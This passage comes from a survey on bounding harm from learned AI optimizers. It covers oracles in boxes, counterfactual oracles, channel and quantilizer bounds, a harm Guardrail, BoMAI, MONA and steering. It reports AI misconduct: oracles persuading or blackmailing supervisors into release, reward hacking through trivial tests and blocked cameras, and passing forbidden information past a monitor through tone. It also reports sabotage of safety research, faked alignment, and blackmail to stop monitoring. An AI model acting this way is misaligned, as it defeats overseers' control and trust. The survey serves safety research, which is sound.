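Nobody knows how deep a dangerous optimizer has to be, so a developer may have to assume that one has formed and ask how much harm it could do. That harm depends on which outputs the optimizer can choose and what happens when people act on them. Some bounds on the harm hold for any objective, but others hold only if the optimizer pursues the reward its designers set, which a learned optimizer may not do.

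### Boxes and oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It runs in a *box*, a computer with no other connection to the world. Even a perfect box lets out answers that people act on. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) analyzes such systems. Building on that work, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways an oracle might get people to release it. An answer could also set off events that lead to the oracle's release without anyone intending it. In informal games where one person plays the oracle and another the supervisor, the oracle player has often talked the supervisor into opening the box.

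Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, rather than estimating how persuasive a real system would be. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers leads to its release, and that release earns the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will then give that answer. Designers can prevent this either by making release earn no reward or by removing the dangerous answer from the oracle's possible answers.

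### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* changes the rewards. After each answer, a random device decides, with some small probability, to erase it. Nobody ever reads an erased answer, but an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a marker that equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

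R = −I_E · (F − o)².

Nobody reads the answer o in the cases that count toward the reward, so it can't influence F in those cases. The expected reward is therefore highest when o is the expected value of F given an erasure.

Suppose the bank forecaster worked this way, with F equal to 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. On days with an erasure, the shaky bank fails with probability 0.4, so the expected score is −0.24 for an answer of 0.4 and −0.54 for an answer of 0.95. Publishing 0.95 on other days might still cause a run, but that would not raise the forecaster's score.

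*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where no one reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world it is actually in.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but not when they were published, because it was predicting what companies would earn without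 a forecast. The Scientist AI's Scaffold would instead publish 10.5 for the company in the example, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where a good warning leads people to prevent what it predicts. An oracle whose goal was to be accurate after publication would have an incentive to avoid such warnings.

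The design restricts which questions people can ask. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer has been erased. Users also must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Feedback is scarce because the oracle learns only from erased answers. With an erasure rate of 1 percent, collecting 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so users would see every answer.

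This assumes that nobody can tamper with the automatic scoring and that the oracle's objective is its score. A learned optimizer could have a different objective, such as making certain banks fail. It could not tell in advance which answers the device would erase, so during training it would have to answer honestly to score well. Once training ended, the scoring would no longer constrain it.

### The channel bound

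The *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a fixed list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. If the list is too long to check, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter answers.

A simple count turns this cutoff into a bound. Suppose the system can send any of 2ᵏ messages, so its channel carries k bits. Let h(m) be the probability that message m leads to a particular kind of harm, and let p be the probability of harm from a message drawn at random:

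p = 2⁻ᵏ · Σ h(m).

No term in a sum of non-negative numbers is larger than the whole sum, so

max h(m) ≤ Σ h(m) = 2ᵏ · p.

The most harmful message is therefore at most 2ᵏ times as dangerous as a random one. Take the system's release as the harm, and suppose a random message leads to it with a probability of one in a billion:

| Bits | Possible messages | Upper bound on harm from the worst message |
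|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.000001 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.034 |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | none (the formula gives 1.07) |

The bound makes no assumption about the optimizer's goal or intelligence. Even a superintelligence with a 20-bit channel can at most pick the worst of about a million messages. But 20 bits can encode only about four letters, and the protection is gone at about six letters.

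The number of bits has to include everything the system can vary, including whether it replies at all. If it can also choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays before it replies, a 20-bit channel becomes a 30-bit one.

The value of p is harder to establish than the number of bits. To support a value of one in a billion by testing, at 95 percent confidence, the developers would have to show people about three billion random messages without a single release. In practice they would have to argue for the figure instead. If there were a million possible messages and even one was certain to cause the harm, p would be at least one in a million, so a value of one in a billion already implies that no such message exists.

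Each kind of harm also needs its own p. An oracle that names which of 32 banks will fail next uses only five bits. If naming a bank at random would start a bank run with probability 0.05, the formula gives 32 × 0.05 = 1.6, which is no useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one. They consider a question suitable if it is *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best after it speaks.

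### How repeated answers use up the allowance

An oracle that answers t questions with k bits each sends kt bits in total. Six five-bit answers carry 30 bits, so if a random series of six leads to harm with probability one in a billion, there is no useful bound on the risk from the worst series. This is because a series can be dangerous as a whole even if none of its answers is dangerous alone. If each answer could do harm only by itself, and a random answer did so with probability one in a billion, six answers would have a combined risk of at most 6 × 32 × 10⁻⁹, or about two in ten million.

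Armstrong and O'Rourke describe designers who trust five-bit messages but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply part of a message that is dangerous even if each half is safe on its own, and both would then benefit from the oracles' release.

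Their remedy is to break a question into parts that people can verify one at a time, scoring and shutting down each oracle before consulting the next. The reward must also be *episodic*, so that an oracle gains nothing from what happens after its own answer. This again assumes that the oracle's objective is the reward. If a network had a goal that extended beyond its own answer, two copies of it could each work out the whole message and send their own part without communicating.

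Replacing the bank forecaster's percentages with three broad risk bands still leaves many possible outputs. Ratings for 12 banks allow 531,441 combinations, or about 19 bits, and ratings for 19 banks allow more than a billion. If the developers want to keep the risk of release below 0.001, and a random set of ratings leads to release with probability one in a billion, they can publish ratings for 12 banks once. To publish again the following week, they would need a new argument, for example that nobody combines the two weeks' ratings.

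### Quantilizers

A limit on message length applies equally to all messages, although some are far more likely than others to come from a sensible person. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that starts from behavior people already trust. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a program meant to make money on the stock market. If the program simply maximizes profit, it ignores whether it causes a crash.

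Taylor's *quantilizer* needs a *base distribution* γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often experienced traders would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they should achieve the goal, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under γ, and draws one of them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, it acts as an experienced trader would in the best 10% of cases.

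The rule never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the hidden cost of action a, which the ranking ignores, then

E[cost of the quantilizer] ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E[cost of the base distribution].

Suppose one order in a million from human traders causes a crash that costs $100 million. The expected cost per order is then $100, and the quantilizer has these limits:

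| Fraction q | Chance of a crash per order, at most | Expected cost per order, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the traders) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |

A maximizer has no such limit. If the order that causes the crash is also the most profitable, it will choose that order every time. The quantilizer can still do better than the people whose actions it samples from. If half of their attempts succeed, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and an accurate ranking always succeeds, at no more than twice their expected cost. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee when the designers know only that the base distribution has an acceptable expected cost.

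The channel bound is the special case in which all 2ᵏ messages are equally likely in the base distribution and q is 2⁻ᵏ, so that only the top-ranked message remains and 1/q is 2ᵏ. Choosing the best of N samples from the base distribution is nearly as safe as quantilizing with q = 1/N. An action can be chosen only if it is sampled, which happens with probability at most N · γ(a), so the expected cost rises by a factor of at most N.

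This last version is useful against a learned optimizer. A simple, trusted program could draw 100 plans from the base distribution and let an untrusted network pick one. Whatever the network's goal, its choice could increase the expected cost at most a hundredfold, because picking one of 100 plans conveys fewer than seven bits. The bound would fail if the network could change the plans or influence the draw.

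The bound then depends on the base distribution. Nobody has a list of all the orders traders might place, so the developers would probably train a network to imitate traders, and that network might itself contain an optimizer. The bound also requires that an action do the same damage whether a person or a machine takes it. One trader selling a certain bond does little damage, but 10,000 copies of a quantilizer could all sell it on the same morning. The developers would need a base distribution over what all the copies do together, and they would have little human experience to base it on.

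The bound also weakens over long tasks. A system that quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the system quantilizes once over whole plans, the factor is at most 10, but this requires a base distribution over whole plans. In either case, the quantilizer never does anything to which the base distribution gives zero probability, so it will not find entirely new strategies.

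### The Guardrail rule

The limits so far depend on how many outputs a system can choose from or how likely people were to choose them. The Scientist AI's Guardrail instead examines each output and estimates its effect. For a harm H, a deployment context c and a candidate answer q, Bengio and colleagues define

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)}.

The Scaffold releases the answer if Δ is below a threshold α. Otherwise it outputs a "no prediction" symbol, and the surrounding system can fall back on a safe default. The designers choose H and α, and they should set α low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

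Suppose H has a probability of 0.001 if the system stays silent, and α is 0.1. An answer that raises this probability to 0.0011 has a Δ of about 0.095, so the Scaffold releases it. An answer that raises it to 0.0012 has a Δ of about 0.18, so the Scaffold withholds it. The threshold limits the relative increase in the odds, because adding α to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^α. An α of 0.1 therefore allows a rise from one in a million to about 1.1 in a million, but also one from 10 percent to almost 11 percent.

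The rule assumes that withholding a forecast is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some situations need a separate analysis because withholding is itself risky. A regulator who gets no forecast may fail to help a bank in time, and depositors could take a missing forecast as a sign of trouble. If withholding the forecast were as likely to start a run as releasing it, Δ would be zero and the Scaffold would release the forecast, however dangerous it was.

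Answers that each pass the Guardrail's test can together raise the probability of harm to an unacceptable level. If the Guardrail compares each answer with silence at that moment, the baseline already includes the effects of earlier answers. Fifty answers that each add just under 0.1 to the log-odds of H could together raise its probability from 0.001 to about 0.13. After 70, the harm would be more likely than not.

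Answers that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. One user might ask which banks own a certain bond, and another whether that bond will soon lose its value. Neither answer might be enough to start a bank run, but someone who had both could start one by publishing them. A Guardrail that evaluates each query without the history of earlier ones would release both answers. Bengio and colleagues make this history an optional part of the context c.

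For this reason Bengio and colleagues keep α separate from A_safe, the log-odds limit for the whole series of releases. If the increases simply add up, a developer with an A_safe of 0.5 could allow 50 answers with an α of 0.01 each, or keep a running total and stop when it reaches A_safe. The developer must first show how the increases from single answers combine in that deployment. Bengio and colleagues leave running totals, resets and changing thresholds for future work.

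The choice of H also becomes harder when the Guardrail faces an optimizer. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because H affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. But an optimizer already present could look for kinds of harm that H doesn't cover, and the Guardrail would have no basis for blocking them.

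### Who runs the check

The Predictor estimates the harm of its own answers, so the Guardrail adds little protection if a single defect or hidden aim affects both its answers and its harm estimates. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, and the harm estimate misses one harmful answer in a thousand. If these failures are independent, one answer in a million is harmful and gets through. If they have the same cause, one in a thousand is, the same as with no Guardrail. The channel bound doesn't have this weakness, because an untrustworthy network cannot change the number of messages.

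Bengio and colleagues therefore can't use the Guardrail as a separate defense against a dishonest Predictor, and have to rely on their theorem about training. A separately trained network could run the check instead, but networks trained on the same data with the same method may well have the same blind spots.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents built by other methods. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause various harms, and people would set how much risk to accept. Safety would then depend less on the agent's honesty, but the agent could search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that can predict the guardrail's decisions and considers 10,000 unrelated harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that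 gets through. Limiting how many plans the agent can try against the guardrail would reduce this risk in the same way as limiting the number of messages.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that plans as well as it can but has no reason to want power outside its box. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards in it are zero. A new episode begins only after the operator has returned and the door has locked again.

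BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode alone. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Taking over a bank or a country would therefore happen too late to increase the reward it maximizes.

BoMAI learns by comparing *world-models*, programs that predict the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. At the start of each episode it picks the most probable world-model and plans with it. Sometimes a human mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI calls on the mentor falls toward zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

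#### The loophole in the computer's memory

The argument so far describes how the rewards work, but BoMAI acts on what its world-model predicts. One world-model might identify the reward with the number the operator types, and another with the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the cell. With the second model, BoMAI would again have a reason to affect the outside world. It might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell, because the model would count this as reward for the current episode.

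Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behavior. This warning also applies to the counterfactual oracle. A diagram can show that the oracle gains nothing from its readers, but the oracle must also believe this.

Past observations can't separate the two world-models, so Cohen and colleagues use the prior. They write each world-model as a program with a limited memory of ℓ cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If outside events don't affect the current rewards, the program can compute those events between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized. If they do, it has to compute them before it outputs the rewards, which takes additional cells. With β = 0.1, ten additional cells reduce the prior weight by a factor of ten billion.

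#### The theorem and its assumption

A world-model is *benign* if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the actions of the same episode have caused. Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call Eventual Benignity, states that

lim P(from some episode on, every world-model BoMAI uses is benign) = 1 as β → 0.

The proof combines three claims:

- BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually predicts the results of its own behavior almost perfectly. This follows from the *Prior Support Assumption*, under which the true world-model is among the candidates.
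- If β is small enough, BoMAI very probably stops choosing world-models that need more memory than the true one. If the true world-model has more than 1,000 times the prior weight of all the larger ones combined, the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to larger ones is below one in 1,000.
- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. This is the *Space Requirements Assumption*.

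The theorem holds because a world-model that remained in use forever without being benign would need both more memory than the true one and no more than the true one, which is a contradiction.

Most of the safety argument depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. It is plausible, since simulating the room and the outside world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. But the assumption compares an approximate world-model with an exact one. An approximate world-model might save a little memory by leaving out details of the room, then use it for a rough model of the outside world. The assumption rules this out for models that are accurate enough, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove it. As first evidence, they found that programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of game-like tasks used more memory in larger environments. This is far from a test of world-models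 that include a room, an operator and a city.

#### What the sealed room leaves open

The theorem guarantees benign world-models from some episode on, but it does not limit how late that episode can be, so it could come after a disaster. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early, especially in episodes led by the mentor, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make detailed plans there.

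BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, an idealized method that considers every line of play in a game and that preceded practical game programs.

A BoMAI with no outside ambitions could still do harm. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to give persuasive answers that may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, since the operators can discover the errors, become better judges and try again, but take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the threat off afterward. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing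 nothing after he leaves.

This reply is correct, but the system is useful only if someone takes its answers out of the room and uses them. BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so it also has no reason to avoid damaging it. A drug design could earn full reward in the room and poison people a year later, so people would still need some way to check the effects of its answers.

The main limitation for learned optimizers is that Cohen and colleagues explicitly wrote BoMAI's algorithm to maximize the reward of one episode. A network trained by gradient descent on one-episode rewards might have learned a goal that extends over many episodes, and Theorem 5 doesn't apply to such a network. A locked room would still keep it from sending anything out during an episode. But once the operator left with its answer, the only remaining limits would be the answer's length and any checks people made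 on it.

### Multiplying outputs and multiplying networks

The channel bound, the quantilizer bound and the Scientist AI's main theorem all multiply a base rate by an amplification factor. All three rely on the fact that if a new distribution makes each bad case at most A times as likely as the old one did, then the total probability of the bad cases is also at most A times what it was.

| Bound | Base rate | Amplification factor | What the product limits |
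|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Harm from a random message (p) | Number of messages (2ᵏ) | Harm from the worst message |
| Quantilizer | Expected cost of the base distribution | 1/q | Expected cost of the chosen action |
| Scientist AI theorem | Largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band (R_shell) | Enrichment by training (C_bad) | Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor |

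The channel and quantilizer bounds apply to outputs, and the developers set the amplification factor themselves. They know that a 20-bit channel multiplies the risk by about a million even if they know nothing about the network behind it, because a more powerful optimizer doesn't change the number of possible messages. In the Scientist AI theorem, the factor C_bad depends on how training selects among possible networks, so the developers can't simply set it, and a different training method could change it by any amount.

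The bounds also weaken for different reasons. The limit on outputs weakens as people use the system, because every further answer adds bits. The limit on networks doesn't depend on how many questions people ask, but it weakens with every new training run. If one run yields a dangerous Predictor with probability at most one in a million, the probability that at least one of 100 runs does so is at most one in 10,000. Drawing a bad network is also much worse than receiving a bad message, because everyone who uses the network gets answers from the same weights.

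A developer can multiply the two kinds of bound if the limit on outputs doesn't depend on the network's honesty. Suppose training yields a dangerous Predictor with probability at most 0.001, and a 20-bit channel limits the probability of harm from any message to 0.001. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor that causes this harm is at most one in a million. A developer can't multiply in the Guardrail's effect the same way, because the theorem already includes it.

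## Experiments on restrictions during training and limits added afterwards

To compare prevention with limitation directly, researchers would train two networks on the same task, keeping one from developing a harmful search procedure and letting the other develop it but restricting its outputs. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In the closest experiments, researchers tried to keep something narrower out of a network during training, such as a way of cheating, a character trait or a body of knowledge. Some also tested a measure added afterwards.

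### Rewarding one step at a time

A system engages in *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some reward hacks take several steps, because an early action increases the reward only through a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method against these multi-step hacks. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

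Suppose the bank forecaster publishes one forecast on Monday and another on Friday, and each is scored. An honest forecast on Monday scores 0.8 but leaves the bank's fate uncertain, so Friday's forecast scores only 0.6. An alarming forecast on Monday scores 0.5 but starts a run on the bank, which makes Friday's forecast easy, so it scores 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the alarming forecast because its total score is higher, 1.5 against 1.4. Myopic training uses only Monday's score to evaluate Monday's forecast, so it reinforces the honest one, which scores 0.8 against 0.5.

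A system that learned only from immediate rewards would miss many useful plans, so MONA adds a second score. An overseer judges how much an action is likely to help later on, and the system receives this approval immediately. If r is the reward for an action a in a state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j,

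whereas MONA looks for the action that maximizes

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which the overseer must give without seeing what the action led to. MONA resembles consequence-invariant training in this respect, but it still rewards immediate results, and a system can still gain by impressing its overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The diagram describes the incentives that training creates. But a MONA agent, unlike the boxed agent BoMAI, is a trained network, so it could acquire goals that don't appear in the diagram.

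### What the MONA agents learned

In the first test environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned reward when the program passed those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. This pattern appeared across ten training runs per method.

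Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers first had to weaken it to leave room for improvement. They told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried during training.

The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases and nationality in every case. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it conveyed nationality through its tone, describing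 the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

The study comes closest to comparing a change in training with a check on outputs in its test of a monitor, which read every rewritten application and penalized any reference to nationality. Both models received almost no penalty, although one was passing nationality along. But the monitor was a weak limit because it only affected the reward and did not block any outputs.

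The result also doesn't show that the monitor taught the model to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably tended to avoid the subject before training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the rates in the first two rows below from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The third row is Heath's own best run with an overseer that learned to give approval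 from examples.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, which nobody would have for a task that people don't know how to do. With learned approval, the agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task. This may be weak evidence about learned approval, because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

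Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account. Agents trained with a longer horizon hacked more often, but agents with a noisy overseer needed a longer horizon to do well. Even when the overseer was very noisy, there was some horizon at which the agents usually performed the task without hacking. In another run, they applied MONA training to an agent that always hacked, and it learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

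A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signaling their price limits through their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this to problems with the training setup and left the environment out of their main results.

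How the overseer arrives at its approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then used the outcome as approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

### The cost of looking only one step ahead

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize the total. In these environments, the extra reward came from trivial tests, forbidden information or a blocked camera, so giving it up was no real loss. The experiments therefore can't show how much performance MONA loses when a surprising strategy is legitimate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would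 probably not have approved it in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the true future value of an action under the best possible policy. They also prove that if approval equals the future value under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. A MONA agent can therefore exceed human performance, but it can hardly learn a strategy whose value its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could still find and fix.

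Developers could also restrict what agents may do. For example, they could keep a system that manages a data center within a safe range of settings, or stop an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. This is sensible when people know which actions are dangerous, but in open-ended settings an agent can usually reach the same result in many other ways.

MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. An action that looks good in the short term may happen to set up a later hack, which the agent can then find with a short horizon. Results also don't consistently improve or worsen as the horizon grows. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Farquhar and colleagues think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one.

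The MONA experiments measured behavior and did not test whether the networks plan internally. A MONA-trained network might still contain a planner, since a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. The MONA paper adds that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

### Loopholes left open during training

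In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit loopholes in programming tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models in the study went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which an instruction during training told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

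Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending its program before any test ran, and its instructions included hints on how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time after only 24 training steps.

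The researchers then measured misalignment with ten scores. Eight came from staged conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or falsely accuse a colleague to gain influence. The average score rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. It also stayed low for models trained on tasks with the loopholes removed and for models with inoculation prompts.

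A loophole in a training environment is an affordance, and closing it after training stops one kind of cheating but leaves the network as it is. In this experiment, closing the loopholes before training also affected how the network developed. A restriction on actions can therefore work as prevention if it is in place while the network is learning. Jose and Stastny did not test models that learned to cheat and then lost access to the loopholes, so their results don't show how much harm a later restriction would have avoided.

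Repairing the environment requires developers to know its loopholes, which was easy here because the researchers had built them in. Inoculation prompting doesn't require a complete list of them, but it doesn't stop the cheating and can even speed it up. The evidence for it is also mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication with other models.

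Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether developers could protect a model before someone else trained it. They wrote roughly 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in training environments, and trained the model on them along with ordinary text. The model then described reward hacking favorably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat in the programming tasks, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers.

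Documents of this kind can steer what a model learns later. In a separate test, the researchers used them to associate reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad intentions. They tested one model and one kind of training, so a larger set of documents or a larger model might give a different result.

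### Steering against a character trait

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to obtain such a vector from nothing more than a written description of the trait. Developers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the network's activations for each group and take the difference:

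v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

They do this at several layers and keep the vector from the layer where it has the strongest effect. If h is the network's activation at that layer and c sets the strength, developers can use the vector in two ways:

- To steer *at use*, they replace h with h − c·v whenever the model writes an answer. The weights stay the same.
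- To steer *preventatively*, they replace h with h + c·v while they fine-tune the model, and stop when the fine-tuning is over.

Developers can add a vector for an unwanted trait during training so that the model itself learns less of the trait. If the training examples show the trait, the added vector already accounts for much of it, so gradient descent changes the weights less to produce it. When the developers remove the vector, much of the trait should disappear.

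Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Tang's team checked this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3, and the answers remained coherent.

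The traits were harder to remove. Fine-tuning without steering raised them from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The table shows how much of them remained at the strongest steering setting. The last column shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, first without steering and then with steering at full strength.

| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Successful attacks |
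|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than hallucination itself. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and the steering largely reversed this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, some of them harmful. On Llama, the rate of successful attacks rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. On the larger Qwen model, one set of tests showed no change, a second showed a small improvement, and a third showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42 to 59 percent. A developer who measured only the trait and general knowledge would have missed these changes in safety.

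Steering at use brought both traits below 6 percent in every model. The remaining rates in the table are much higher, but the two methods had different starting points. Tang and colleagues applied steering at use to the original models, which had never learned the trait from the fine-tuning data, so their results don't show which method works better on a trait that training has already strengthened. They also tried each setting only once.

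They did not measure MMLU for steering during use, so the comparison of general ability has to draw on other work. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points. The method was supposed to alter only dishonest text, but it also altered neutral text, which it misclassified as dishonest. Using the same method to make the model more compassionate left its abilities largely unaffected. How much steering during use reduces general ability thus depends on the trait and on how well the method detects the text it should alter.

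### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

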